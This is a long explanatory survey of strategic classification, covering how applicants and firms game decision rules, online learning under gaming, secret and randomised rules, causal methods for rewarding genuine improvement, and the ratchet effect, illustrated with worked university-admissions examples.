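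Subsidising the disadvantaged group seems an obvious remedy, but it can leave that group worse off. Suppose group B is now the majority, so the university prefers the threshold that is perfect for B, 0.6. It then pays a third of group B's gaming costs. Members of B can now add 0.15, and the university's best threshold rises to 0.65. A member of B with an ungamed score of 0.55 used to spend 0.50 to get in and now spends 0.67, even after the subsidy. Nobody in B is better off, and group A faces a higher threshold too. The university gains because fewer unqualified members of A get in. (This leaves aside what the subsidy costs it.)

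Hu and colleagues prove that subsidies for gaming can do harm, although they can also make the principal's mistakes less unequal. They add that, in many of the harmful cases, everyone would have preferred that nobody could game. The model covers only spending on gaming, so these results are not an argument against paying for lessons that make applicants better students.

### Learning the rule over many rounds

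The university in the example knew what gaming cost applicants and which ungamed scores belonged to qualified ones. A principal without this knowledge has to learn from agents who respond to each rule it tries. As with retraining, it can do well by one standard and badly by another. Ordinary regret compares its mistakes with those the best fixed rule would have made on the features agents actually reported, while Stackelberg regret compares them with those the best fixed rule would have made if agents had responded to that rule.

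Suppose the university uses a threshold of 0.6 for 1,000 applicants and makes about 100 mistakes. No other threshold would have done better on the scores it received, so its ordinary regret is about zero. But if it had announced 0.7, it would have made no mistakes, so its Stackelberg regret is about 100.

This university could have kept both kinds of regret low by using 0.7 from the start. Chen, Liu and Podimata proved in 2020 that this isn't always possible. Podimata's survey describes settings in which every method that keeps ordinary regret low has Stackelberg regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and every method that keeps Stackelberg regret low has ordinary regret that grows the same way. A principal that wants the best rule to announce therefore can't rely on a method designed to fit past data well.

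Dong and colleagues developed the first online method for strategic classification in 2018. In their model, each agent tries to maximise how far it scores above the line, minus its costs. The paper gives conditions on those costs under which the principal's loss is a convex function of its rule, which means roughly that the loss has a single valley. The principal can then try slightly different rules and move in the direction that lowers the loss. With this method, the principal's Stackelberg regret per round shrinks towards zero.

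This approach doesn't work when agents care only about passing. If a qualified applicant has an ungamed score of 0.55, the university classifies her correctly at any threshold up to 0.75 and wrongly at any higher one. The university therefore usually learns nothing from small changes to the threshold.

Chen and colleagues instead use a limit on how far agents can move. Suppose no applicant can change her score by more than 0.2. An applicant who reports 0.95 must have an ungamed score of at least 0.75, so she would have passed at any threshold up to 0.75. An applicant who reports 0.3 can't have started above 0.5, so she would have failed at any threshold above 0.7. The university can therefore use each report to work out what would have happened under many rules it didn't use. Agents don't have to choose their best response for the method to work, but they do have to stay within the limit.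 The principal also has to know the limit and some facts about the ungamed data, and the calculations can be slow.

The Strategic Perceptron, which Ahmadi and colleagues introduced in 2021, is faster. It adapts the perceptron, a classic method that draws a line between two groups and adjusts it after each mistake. If a clear gap separates qualified from unqualified agents before anyone games, the strategic version makes a limited number of mistakes, however many agents arrive. The principal doesn't need to know the cost of gaming in advance, but agents do have to respond exactly as the model predicts. The other method relies on a known limit instead, so neither is better for every principal.

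Some standard methods fail completely without such changes. The halving method keeps every candidate rule that fits the data so far and follows their majority vote. It makes few mistakes on ordinary data, but Podimata reports that Ahmadi and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can keep making mistakes forever when agents game. Their replacement limits the number of mistakes to roughly the number of ways an agent can game multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate rules.

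### Working out which reports are real

These online methods assume that the principal eventually learns whether each agent was qualified, including the agents it rejected. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies gaming when the principal learns this only about the agents it accepts, a problem known as selective labels. (The title refers to finding out whether an apple is good by tasting it.) Employers face both problems, since some applicants add keywords in white text to fool the software that scans their applications, and employers don't learn whether the applicants they rejected were qualified.

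The principal can use the agents' own self-interest to identify some reports as genuine. In the university example, where nobody can add more than 0.2, the method would work roughly as follows:

1. The university accepts the first few applicants whatever their scores. They have no reason to game, so it can use their results to make a first estimate of how quality depends on the score.
2. It works out which ungamed scores seem good enough, say 0.5 and above, and sets the threshold 0.2 higher, at 0.7.
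3. It trusts the score of an accepted applicant only if it is strictly above 0.7. Applicants don't game more than they need to, so anyone who games stops at exactly 0.7, and a score of 0.8 must be real.
4. It updates its estimate with the trusted scores and repeats the last three steps.

The university ignores scores of exactly 0.7 even though it later learns how those students did. If it treated those scores as genuine, its estimate would stay wrong no matter how many applicants it saw.

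Harris and colleagues compare the method with the best rule for agents who never game, which is a stricter standard than Stackelberg regret. If agents are varied enough, the total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of agents, so the average shortfall per agent roughly halves each time that number quadruples.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows, because fewer agents end up clearly above the line and the principal has fewer reports it can trust. Harris and colleagues therefore offer an alternative in which the principal accepts everyone during a longer trial period and then fixes its rule. The shortfall grows faster, with the two-thirds power of the number of agents, but depends much less on the number of features. For example, if agents have ten features, all lie at a distance of 1 from the centre of the data, and can move by 0.2, the first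 method has the better guarantee only after hundreds of billions of agents, ignoring constants that the formulas omit.

Both guarantees assume that the agents are a random sample from one population. A third method still works in theory if an adversary chooses which agents arrive, but with ten features the principal would need about 4,000 times as many agents to halve its average loss.

The test for genuine reports also depends on agents knowing where the threshold is. Harris and colleagues allow for agents who overshoot it by a limited amount. An applicant who has to guess the threshold might overshoot by much more, and one who plans to apply again might game even when the university accepts everyone.

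### Unknown costs and imperfect responses

A principal rarely knows exactly what gaming costs. According to Podimata, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld showed in 2024 that a principal who plans for a single cost has no useful guarantee unless that cost is exactly right. They recommend minimising the worst error across a range of plausible costs. Suppose the university knows only that gaming costs between 4 and 10 per unit, so applicants can add between 0.1 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.675 misclassifies at most 7.5 per cent of them, whereas a threshold of 0.7, based on an assumed cost of 5, could misclassify 10 per cent.

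Hardt and colleagues' method did well in the spam test despite inaccurate costs. The two results are compatible because a guarantee has to cover the worst possible data, and the spam data may have been much easier.

Some agents may also not game even when they would benefit from it. Suppose some applicants don't know how to game or think it is wrong, and they are equally common at every score. If 60 per cent of applicants game, a threshold of 0.7 misclassifies 8 per cent and a threshold of 0.5 misclassifies 12 per cent. If only 40 per cent game, the two figures swap, and the university would do better to ignore gaming and use 0.5. The thresholds also harm different people, because 0.5 admits unqualified applicants who game, while 0.7 rejects qualified applicants who don't.

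Jagadeesan and colleagues showed in 2021 that standard methods can break down when agents don't best-respond exactly. They propose a model in which each agent responds to a slightly distorted version of the rule, so some overshoot the threshold and others fall short. This seems closer to how people behave than a model in which everyone who games stops at the same score. The principal must still estimate how distorted the agents' view is.

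In the spam and credit-score experiments, a formula produced the agents' responses, so neither can show whether real people game as the models predict. The field experiment Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran in Kenya, which Ball cites, is more informative because real people responded to the rules. But the success of the rule that allowed for their responses doesn't show that people made exact best responses, because even a rough prediction of how people will respond can be better than none.

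### Secret and random rules

Hardt and colleagues doubt that a principal can rely on secrecy to prevent gaming, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. Regulations also sometimes require the principal to disclose its rule. At best, if the rule did stay secret, nobody would game, the university could use a threshold of 0.5 without making any mistakes, and qualified applicants wouldn't have to do anything extra to get in.

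Secrecy can also backfire when agents guess the rule wrongly. Suppose the university expects gaming and sets a secret threshold of 0.7, but applicants believe it is 0.6. Those who need to game stop at 0.6, and those who already have 0.6 or more do nothing. The university then rejects every qualified applicant below 0.7, a fifth of all applicants. If it had published the threshold, it would have made no mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) call the increase in error from hiding a rule the price of opacity. They find conditions under which it is positive, as here, and others under which it is negative.

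A random rule can discourage gaming without secrecy. Suppose the university announces that applicants who score 0.4 or less have no chance of admission, those who score 0.6 or more are certain to get in, and the chance rises evenly in between. Between those scores, each extra 0.01 raises an applicant's chance by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.05 to her but also costs her 0.05, so nobody gains by gaming. The university misclassifies 5 per cent of applicants on average, half as many as it would with a fixed threshold of 0.6.

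When everyone faces the same costs, a fixed threshold of 0.7 is still more accurate. But with groups A and B in equal numbers, the lottery matches the 5 per cent error of the best fixed threshold and treats the groups alike, because neither has any reason to game. Braverman and Garg showed in 2020 that a principal may need a random rule to maximise accuracy, and that noisier features sometimes improve both accuracy and fairness between groups.

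In Ball's model of credit scoring, by contrast, random noise didn't reduce gaming, because the decision already rose smoothly with the score. In the admissions example, noise removes a sudden jump that made a small increase in score very valuable. The drawback of noise is that two applicants with the same score can get different decisions, and Podimata warns that the law may not allow this.

A principal can also keep just one part of its rule secret, such as a fairness constraint. Many methods adjust the rule to satisfy such a constraint, for example by accepting the same share of each group. If the principal publishes the constraint, members of an advantaged group may exploit it so effectively that the gap between groups becomes wider than it would be without the constraint. But Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Partial Fairness Awareness* that, in their model, hiding the constraint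 makes agents aim at the wrong target, so they spend more on gaming and the principal accepts fewer qualified people.

Under one proposal, the principal publishes a list of possible constraints but doesn't reveal which one it uses, and agents learn from repeated decisions. In tests on real and synthetic data, this led to smaller gaps between groups and more acceptances of qualified agents than either full disclosure or full secrecy.

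However, Lv and colleagues also prove that agents eventually work out which constraint applies. They can then exploit it as if the principal had published it, so some of the benefit may last only while they are learning. The scheme suits agents who face the same rule many times. A university applicant who applies only once could learn the constraint only from other people's results.

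## Telling gaming from improvement

If some of an applicant's extra effort makes her a better student, the university should want more of it, though strategic classification mostly treats extra effort as something to deter or correct for. The university needs to know which parts of its rule reward learning and which reward drill. It can't learn this from records of past students alone, because a measure can predict an outcome well without affecting it.

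In the example of the school that counts the books in children's homes, books may predict results because parents who read buy them and also help with homework. If the time parents spend helping with homework predicts results equally well, someone who cares only about prediction has no reason to prefer either measure. But rewarding homework help, unlike rewarding books, may help children learn more. Research on causal strategic classification studies how a principal can find out which measures affect the outcome and reward those.

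A principal that only selects people doesn't always need to know whether what it measures causes the outcome. If families couldn't respond to the rule, the number of books they own would predict results as well as before. The principal needs to know once agents can change what the rule measures.

### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that a principal who wants agents to improve can't avoid asking which features cause the outcome. They represent features and outcomes as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second.

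The proof is a reduction, which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. Roughly, suppose someone had a general method for designing rules that make agents improve, and the method also revealed when no such rule exists. It could then be applied to two variables that go together, for example attendance at a revision class and course marks, when nobody knows which causes which. Marks are the outcome, and agents can change only their attendance. A rule that rewards attendance produces improvement if attendance raises marks, but no rule based on attendance does if good students just like going to class. The method's answer therefore shows which variable causes the other, and repeating the exercise for every linked pair gives the direction of every arrow in the causal graph.

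Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as working out what causes what, which can't always be done from observational data alone. For example, if two variables have a linear relationship with normally distributed errors, the data fit either causal direction equally well.

The result applies to a method that would work on every problem, so particular cases may be easier. A university that knows from teaching trials that algebra lessons raise marks can reward algebra without understanding the rest of the graph. A principal can also run experiments, and most of the later work relies on them.

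### Rules that make useful effort worthwhile

A principal that knows what causes the outcome may still be unable to reward those causes, because its reward rule can use only what it observes. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) shows when a rule can reward them. In the paper's model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort between activities, each of which raises one or more measures.

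Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to an applicant's test score and 3 to her coursework mark. An hour of drill adds 5 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying adds 5 to the coursework mark alone. If the university uses only the test, she drills. If it weights the two measures equally, an hour of study raises her average by 3 points and an hour of drill or copying raises it by 2.5, so she studies. Any weight on the test between 40 and 60 per cent has the same effect.

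Now suppose drill and copying each add 7 points an hour. If the weights on the two measures add up to 1, at least one of them is worth 3.5 points an hour or more, while study is still worth 3, so no weights will make her study. In general, for weights to work, the agent must not be able to replace the desired effort with a mix of other activities that raises every measure at least as much and takes less effort. Replacing an hour of study takes 1.2 hours in the original case (0.6 of drill and 0.6 of copying), but only about 0.86 hours in the new one.

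Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any reasonable rule can induce the desired effort, a linear rule can too. A rule is reasonable, roughly, if scoring higher on a measure never hurts the agent. So a university that can't find suitable weights won't solve the problem with a more complicated formula. It needs to add another measure or make gaming harder.

In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) instead look for the evaluation rule that improves agents the most. If the rule is a linear score and the principal can observe only some of the qualities it cares about, the best rule projects the true goal onto the observable qualities. In the terms of the multitask model, this is the observable direction with the smallest angle to the goal. For example, a university that values mathematics, writing and teamwork equally, but can't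 observe teamwork, should weight mathematics and writing equally.

The problem is harder when the rule is a threshold, because a threshold motivates only those just below it. Suppose 70 per cent of applicants have a quality of 0.4 and the rest 0.6, and all are willing to learn enough to raise their quality by up to 0.2 if that gets them a place. A threshold of 0.6 raises average quality by 0.14, while a threshold of 0.8 raises it by only 0.06. A university that wants to admit only the best applicants might still prefer 0.8. Haghtalab and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a threshold rule that achieves at least a quarter of the greatest possible improvement, if agents' features are spread out smoothly enough and the principal can find where many of them cluster.

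A change can also improve the outcome without being the one the principal prefers. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of heart disease. A better diet and cholesterol-lowering medication both reduce the risk, so neither is gaming, but a doctor may prefer that patients change their diet where they can.

The model counts indirect effects. Suppose a unit of effort on diet raises a patient's diet score by 1 and, through it, improves her cholesterol score by 0.5. A unit of effort on medication improves her cholesterol score by 1 and is equally hard for her. If an insurer rewards only the cholesterol score, with a weight of 1, a unit of effort earns her 0.5 when spent on diet and 1 when spent on medication. If the insurer also gives the diet score a weight of 0.6, a unit of effort on diet earns her 1.1.

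How patients respond depends on their costs. If the cost of each activity is proportional to the effort and the costs add up, a patient puts all her effort into whichever activity gives the highest return per unit of cost, so the new weight moves her entirely from medication to diet. If concentrating on one activity has a higher cost than spreading effort, she does some of both. When this cost is based on squared effort, Efthymiou and colleagues' measure of desirable effort, which runs from 0 to 1, rises from 0.45 to 0.74.

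It is easy to check whether a rule induces enough desirable effort, but finding such a rule can be hard. When the principal wants to encourage several features, the average of two good rules may be a bad one, so standard optimisation methods can fail to find a good rule. This problem doesn't arise with a single desirable feature under the costs in the example. In other cases, the principal can limit how much its rule rewards undesirable features, although that doesn't guarantee any particular level of desirable effort.

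When agents don't know the exact weights, they also tend to put their effort into features that they expect to matter more and whose importance they are surer about. A vague rule could therefore push patients towards medication if they know how medication affects their score but can only guess how a better diet would. That seems a good reason for an insurer to be especially clear about how it rewards diet.

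### Three aims, three weights

*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives methods for three aims that a principal may have when agents' efforts can change the outcome: improving agents' outcomes, predicting those outcomes accurately, and estimating the true effect of each feature. These aims can require different rules.

Suppose a university predicts each applicant's future mark from a test score, and applicants want a high prediction. The weight is the number of marks the university adds to its prediction for each point of score. Without effort, scores would be spread evenly from 10 to 70. Effort raises every score by 50 times the weight, so a weight of 0.4 adds 20 points. Each point truly raises the eventual mark by 0.2. Applicants who start with higher scores also come from better schools, which adds a further 0.3 marks for each point of starting score.

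Among applicants who face the same rule, each extra point therefore goes with 0.5 more marks. Suppose also that the mean mark would be 58 at a weight of zero, and that the test's maximum of 100 limits the weight to 0.6.

| Weight | Aim it serves best | Mean mark | Typical prediction error due to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Matching the true effect | 60 | 5.2 marks |
| 0.5 | Accurate prediction | 63 | 0 |
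| 0.6 | Better outcomes | 64 | 1.7 marks |

The errors are calculated on the assumption that the university corrects its average prediction after each change of weight. Marks keep rising with the weight because the university doesn't bear the burden of applicants' effort. If starting scores were unrelated to school quality, the true effect and the best predictive weight would both be 0.2, but the university would still get higher marks by setting a higher weight.

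A university would go wrong if it used the predictive weight to decide how hard to push applicants. If it read 0.5 as the effect of one extra point, it would expect a 10-point rise in scores to bring 5 more marks, when the rise would bring only 2.

### Changes of rule as experiments

Each time a principal retrains, its new rule gives agents a reason to change some features more than others. *Gaming Helps!* (Bechavod et al., 2021) shows that this can reveal which features matter. Suppose that in a university's old data, applicants with higher test scores always own proportionally more practice books. The university can't tell which of the two matters for marks, so it gives some weight to each. Applicants then buy books, because that is easier than raising their scores. The new students have more books than earlier students with the same scores, but they earn the same marks. When the university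 fits a line to the old and new data together, the weight on books falls to zero.

In the earlier models, gaming removed information because agents differed in hidden gaming ability, but here it adds information by separating two measures that used to move together. Bechavod and colleagues can rely on ordinary regression because they assume there is no confounder, meaning a hidden characteristic that affects both the features and the outcome. In the test example, school quality is a confounder and would bias the estimate no matter how many students the university observed.

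*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) deals with confounders by treating the rule as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that changes the features but affects the outcome only through them. In the paper's model, an agent's features are *x* = *b* + *Ea*, where *b* is the features she would have without effort, *a* is her hidden effort, and *E* describes how effort changes her features. Effort reduces her payoff by ½|*a*|², so her best response to the weights *θ* is *a* = *E*ᵀ*θ*. Her outcome is *y* = *θ*\*·*x* + *o*, where *θ*\* is the true effect of each feature and *o* covers everything else. The quantities *b*, *E* and *o* can all be related, as when applicants from better schools start ahead, gain more from each hour of work and do better at university regardless of their features.

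The rule is a valid instrument under three conditions:

- It changes agents' features.
- It affects their outcomes only through those features.
- It is independent of agents' hidden characteristics.

The principal can ensure the last condition by choosing weights at random around a reasonable rule. Suppose the university in the example tells some randomly chosen applicants that the weight is 0.4 and the others that it is 0.6, and later sees everyone's marks.

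| | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean test score | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Mean mark | 62 | 64 | 2 |

The method then has three steps.

1. Regress scores on the weight. Scores rise by 10 points when the weight rises by 0.2, a slope of 50.
2. Regress marks on the weight. Marks rise by 2, a slope of 10.
3. Divide the slope for marks by the slope for scores. The result is 0.2 marks per point.

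Apart from chance, both groups have the same mix of good and bad schools, so school quality can't explain the difference in marks between them. A plain regression within either group would still give 0.5. With several measures, the last step uses a matrix inverse instead of a division, and the university has to vary the weights independently enough to separate their effects.

The estimate becomes more precise with more agents and larger differences between the rules. Suppose the part of the mark that the score doesn't affect has a standard deviation of 10. With 400 applicants under each weight, the university could place the effect between about 0.06 and 0.34 with 95 per cent confidence. If the weights differed by only 0.1, it would need four times as many applicants for the same precision. A university may therefore have to choose between running a useful experiment and treating applicants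 alike. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that people may see random rules as unfair in some settings, and suggest keeping the variation to an acceptable level.

The method can also use old data if the rule changed for reasons unrelated to who was applying. Many real changes don't meet this condition. For example, the University of California stopped using test scores just as the pandemic disrupted schooling, so its applicants changed at the same time as its rule.

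### A test with simulated applicants

Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants based on the SAT scores, high school GPAs and college GPAs of 1,000 real students. The applicants came from two backgrounds. Disadvantaged applicants started with lower SAT scores and grades, needed more effort to raise them, and had lower college GPAs than other applicants with the same scores and grades. In the simulation, an extra point of high school GPA raised college GPA by 0.5, and the SAT score had no effect on it.

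Over 5,000 rounds, the ordinary regression estimate stayed at about 0.05 points of college GPA per 100-point rise in SAT scores, although the true effect was zero. The instrumental-variable estimate approached zero, and its error roughly halved each time the number of rounds quadrupled.

The simulation followed the model, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. It isn't evidence about the real SAT, because Harris and colleagues built in the assumption that the SAT has no effect on college grades, which they admit may be contentious. They warn that biased estimates could lead universities to use the SAT by mistake. Using it would be a mistake if the aim is to encourage useful effort. But a university that wants to admit students who will do well has a reason to use the SAT, because a score can help predict college grades without affecting them.

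Harris and colleagues also argue that causal weights are fairer. Suppose two applicants are identical in everything that affects their marks, but one of them can afford an interview coach. If the rule rewards polish at interview, and polish doesn't affect marks, it predicts higher marks for her even though she will do no better. They prove that a rule with the true causal weights treats similar people similarly, and that under other rules the gap between two such people can be arbitrarily large. Their definition of similarity considers only features that affect the outcome, so the definition itself favours causal weights. In the example with one test, those weights also predict worse, because they don't use a high starting score as evidence about an applicant's school.

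The estimates can also help with prediction. A principal that has estimated how features respond to its rule and how they affect outcomes can account for both when it adjusts the rule. Harris and colleagues give a method for this when everyone converts effort into features equally well, but the method can settle on a rule that is better than similar rules and worse than a very different one.

### When the experiment misleads

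The estimate can be wrong if the rule changes something unmeasured that also affects the outcome. Suppose the heavier weight leads applicants to read less outside the syllabus, which lowers each applicant's marks by 1. Mean marks then rise by 1 instead of 2, and the university estimates that a point of score adds 0.1 marks when it really adds 0.2. In the model of Shavit and colleagues, agents can change such unmeasured attributes, so the rule isn't a valid instrument. Harris and colleagues suggest that their own model fits admissions, where confounders such as family background are hard to change, and that the model of Shavit and colleagues fits car insurance, where drivers can become more careful in ways the insurer doesn't see.

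Admissions may fit less well, because study itself is partly unmeasured. Suppose that 2 of the 10 extra points come from study, which raises marks by 1 for each point, and the other 8 come from drill, which doesn't raise marks. The estimate is again 0.2, but this is an average of 1 for study and 0 for drill, weighted by how many points applicants gained from each in response to this particular change. If the university then introduces a test that is harder to drill for, the average will change.

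The estimated effect of the rule on marks is still valid in both cases, because the university assigned the weights by lot. The heavier weight raised marks by 1 in the case with less reading and by 2 in the case with drill. Only the final division gives a wrong result, and a principal that just wants better outcomes can skip it. Shavit and colleagues' method varies the weight on each measure and measures how the average outcome changes, which works even when agents change attributes that nobody measures. It doesn't show why outcomes improved, so it is less useful for choosing new measures.

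Selection causes a different problem. Harris and colleagues assume that the principal sees every agent's outcome, but a university sees marks only for the students it admits, and a new rule can change whom it admits. Suppose the university in the example admits everyone who scores at least 60. Under the heavier weight, applicants with lower starting scores also reach 60, so the admitted students come from worse schools on average.

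| Students whose marks the university sees | Difference in mean score | Difference in mean mark | Estimated effect of a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Those who score 60 or more | 5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| The top half under each weight | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

With the fixed cut-off, the university would conclude that higher scores reduce marks, even though every applicant had improved. Admitting the top half under each weight avoids the error here because everyone adds the same number of points, so the same kinds of applicant get in. If applicants differed in gaming ability, their ranking would change and the bias could return.

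*Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2024) finds that a principal's best selection rule is a compromise between picking the best agents and encouraging agents to improve, so the rule relies on deliberately wrong predictions. The paper also gives conditions under which a principal can still recover the true effects from the agents it selects.

Competition between principals makes this harder. When one university changes its admission rule, it changes which applicants are left for its rivals, and so changes the rivals' estimates. Vo and colleagues propose a procedure that all the universities follow together, which may be difficult to arrange between institutions that compete for students.

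### Sequences of decisions

So far, each decision has affected only one agent. A shop that recommends products also uses up stock, which limits what it can recommend to the next customer. Yu, Yang and Fan (2022), in *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry*, combine such effects with hidden behaviour in what they call a strategic Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a series of decisions in which each action earns a reward and helps determine the next state of the system. In the strategic version, a new agent responds at each step:

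1. The principal sees the current state and takes an action.
2. An agent with a private type, which the principal can't see, chooses the hidden action that gives her the most immediately.
3. The principal sees some feedback, which depends on her type and her action.
4. The principal receives a reward, and the system moves to its next state. Both can depend on her type as well as on the feedback.

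*The Sample Complexity of Online Strategic Decision Making with Information Asymmetry* (Hu, Ai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model to describe both recommendation and admissions.

| Part of the model | Recommendation | Admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's action | The product it recommends | The rule for assessing applicants |
| Private type | The customer's tastes | Scores without effort, and how far effort raises them |
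| Hidden action | Deciding what to buy | Studying or preparing for tests |
| Observed feedback | The product she buys | Test scores and school grades |
| Reward | Profit from the customer | How well the student does at university |
| How type affects the reward directly | Willingness to buy accessories | Barriers that hold some students back at university |

In the recommendation case, the shop sees what the customer buys, so her action doesn't stay hidden. Her tastes do, and they affect both her purchase and the shop's profit, so a plain regression of profit on purchases is biased. The example covers customers who ignore recommendations but not creators who make clickbait. Profit is also a proxy if the platform's true reward is a satisfied customer.

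In the admissions case, Hu and colleagues describe the reward as the predicted outcome, such as a student's overall GPA. To learn about its true reward, the university has to use the student's actual outcome instead of its own prediction.

### Learning from past decisions

Yu and colleagues assume that the principal has records of *K* past sequences of decisions and wants to find the best policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Their algorithm, PLAN, uses the state and the principal's action together as the instrument. Suppose the shop recommended the same product to many customers while its stock levels were the same. Their tastes vary, but if tastes are unrelated to the state and the recommendation, the effects of taste on profit average out across the group. The errors of a correct model of how purchases affect profit should therefore average zero within each such group, even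 though they don't among customers who bought the same product.

PLAN keeps every model of rewards and state changes that comes close enough to meeting this condition. It then calculates how well each policy would do under the least favourable of those models and picks the policy with the best result. This caution matters because old data may contain little information about some policies. Suppose the data suggest that a familiar policy would earn between 58 and 62, and that a policy the shop has rarely tried would earn between 40 and 80. PLAN chooses the familiar one because its worst case is 58 rather than 40.

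The gap between PLAN's policy and the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K* in the standard cases, so four times as much data halves it. The method can handle much more general relationships than the linear ones in Harris and colleagues' model, but the guarantee needs several things to be true:

- The records cover the situations that the best policy would lead to, though they needn't cover every policy.
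- The principal's actions change the feedback enough to reveal its effects. If customers ignored every recommendation, recommendations would say nothing about what purchases do to profit.
- The set of models that the algorithm considers includes the truth, or comes close to it.
- Each agent's type is independent of the other agents' types and of the states and actions up to that point.

The principal must also know how types are distributed among the agents it is planning for, what those agents want, and how the feedback depends on their type and the principal's action. Yu and colleagues treat these as known because the records never show types or hidden actions. A university, for example, would need to know how many of next year's applicants can afford tutors and how tutoring will affect their scores. If next year's applicants were just like this year's, the university could estimate how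 scores respond overall from its records, but for a different population it would need information from outside them.

### Learning while deciding

Hu and colleagues let the principal learn as it goes and apply the results to a different population. Their example is a treatment tested in New York for use in Los Angeles. A university might similarly learn from its current applicants to choose a rule for a region where it is about to start recruiting.

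Each action now depends on earlier results, so the data points are no longer independent and Yu and colleagues' proof doesn't apply. The principal also has a reason to experiment. The algorithm again keeps the models that fit the data, but it chooses the policy that does best under the most favourable one. Given the earlier choice, it would try the policy that might earn 80. If that policy does badly, the principal drops the models that were too optimistic about it.

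The number of runs the principal needs to find a policy within *ε* of the best grows as 1/*ε*², ignoring logarithmic terms. As with PLAN, halving *ε* takes four times as many runs. No method can improve on this rate in general. The number of runs also grows in proportion to how weakly the principal's actions affect the feedback, and to how many times larger the same model's squared errors could be in the new population than in the old one. If they could be three times as large, the bound on the number of runs triples.

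In Hu and colleagues' recommendation example, a run is a year of twelve monthly decisions. A shop could never complete hundreds of these runs one after another, so the guarantee would be useful in practice only if the shop could carry out many runs at once, perhaps in separate branches. The algorithm also updates its policy after each run, which is difficult when rewards are delayed. A university, for example, has to wait a year or more for its students' results, and never gets them for the applicants it rejects.

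The principal doesn't need to know the distribution of types in the population it learns from, but as with PLAN, it must know the distribution in the new population and how feedback there depends on type. Hu and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation, but argue that a principal could estimate the types from passive observation and that market research often reveals how people will respond. The second claim seems optimistic for gaming, because agents have reason to hide it.

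Both guarantees also depend on agents being myopic, meaning that each maximises her payoff this round and ignores how her behaviour will affect later rules. That is reasonable for an applicant who applies once, but not for the film viewer who ignored comedies she liked so that the service would keep showing her horror films. Her tastes also stay the same at every step, and the service bases each new recommendation on her earlier responses, so the recommendations depend on her hidden type and the service can no longer use them as an instrument.

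## Agents who look ahead

Agents who return, like the film viewer, can also gain by looking worse than they are. A salesperson who could close twelve deals a month may stop at ten if she expects twelve to become her next target. This isn't gaming as defined earlier, because she lowers the proxy instead of raising it, and the true reward falls too. The principal never sees the two missing deals, so ten looks like her maximum in its records.

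### Targets that follow performance

Economists call this the ratchet effect. It was a familiar problem in Soviet planning, where a factory that met its target got a higher one in later years (Bhaskar, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*). In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) modelled a factory that weighs the reward for producing more now against the harder targets that follow.

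In a simple version, the factory earns *b* for each unit of output above its target. The next target moves by a share *λ* of the gap between output and the current target. The factory values money next year at *δ* times the same money now.

Suppose it produces one extra unit this year and then returns to its usual output. It earns *b* now. Next year's target is higher by *λ*, the following year's by *λ*(1 − *λ*), and so on as the target drifts back. The discounted cost of these higher targets is

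*b*(*δλ* + *δ*²*λ*(1 − *λ*) + …) = *bδλ*/(1 − *δ*(1 − *λ*)).

Subtracting this from *b* leaves the effective incentive:

*b*(1 − *δ*)/(1 − *δ*(1 − *λ*)).

With *δ* = 0.9 and *λ* = 0.5, the factory responds as if the bonus were only 18 per cent of *b*.

| Share of the gap added to the target, *λ* | *δ* = 0.5 | *δ* = 0.9 | *δ* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 53% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 2% |
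| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |

The increases in the target eventually add up to exactly one unit, so a factory that didn't discount at all would gain nothing by producing more. The planner could restore the original incentive by paying 5.5 times the bonus, but one lucky or unlucky year would then move the factory's income 5.5 times as much. The planner could also choose a smaller *λ*, but the target would then take longer to catch up when a new machine made the work easier.

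### Hiding ability

Weitzman's factory knows the formula for its future targets, but in practice planners usually revise their schemes as they please. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, model a planner who doesn't know how productive a firm is and can't promise what it will do after finding out.

Suppose an able firm can produce *y* units at a cost of *y*²/4 and a weak firm at a cost of *y*²/2, and the planner thinks the two equally likely. Output is worth 1.5 a unit, and each unit of money the planner pays has a social cost of 0.5, for example because taxes distort the economy. If there were only one year, the planner's best linear scheme would pay 0.9 for each unit above a quota of 0.45. A weak firm would produce 0.9 units and break even, while an able firm would produce 1.8 units and earn a profit of 0.405.

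If there is a second year, an able firm that makes 1.8 units in the first year reveals that it is able. The planner then offers it 1 for each unit above a quota of 1, which leaves it no profit in the second year. If the firm instead makes 0.9 units in the first year, as a weak firm would, its profit that year falls from 0.405 to about 0.20, but it gets the old scheme again and earns 0.405 in the second year. It therefore does better by hiding its ability if it values money next year more than half as much as money now.

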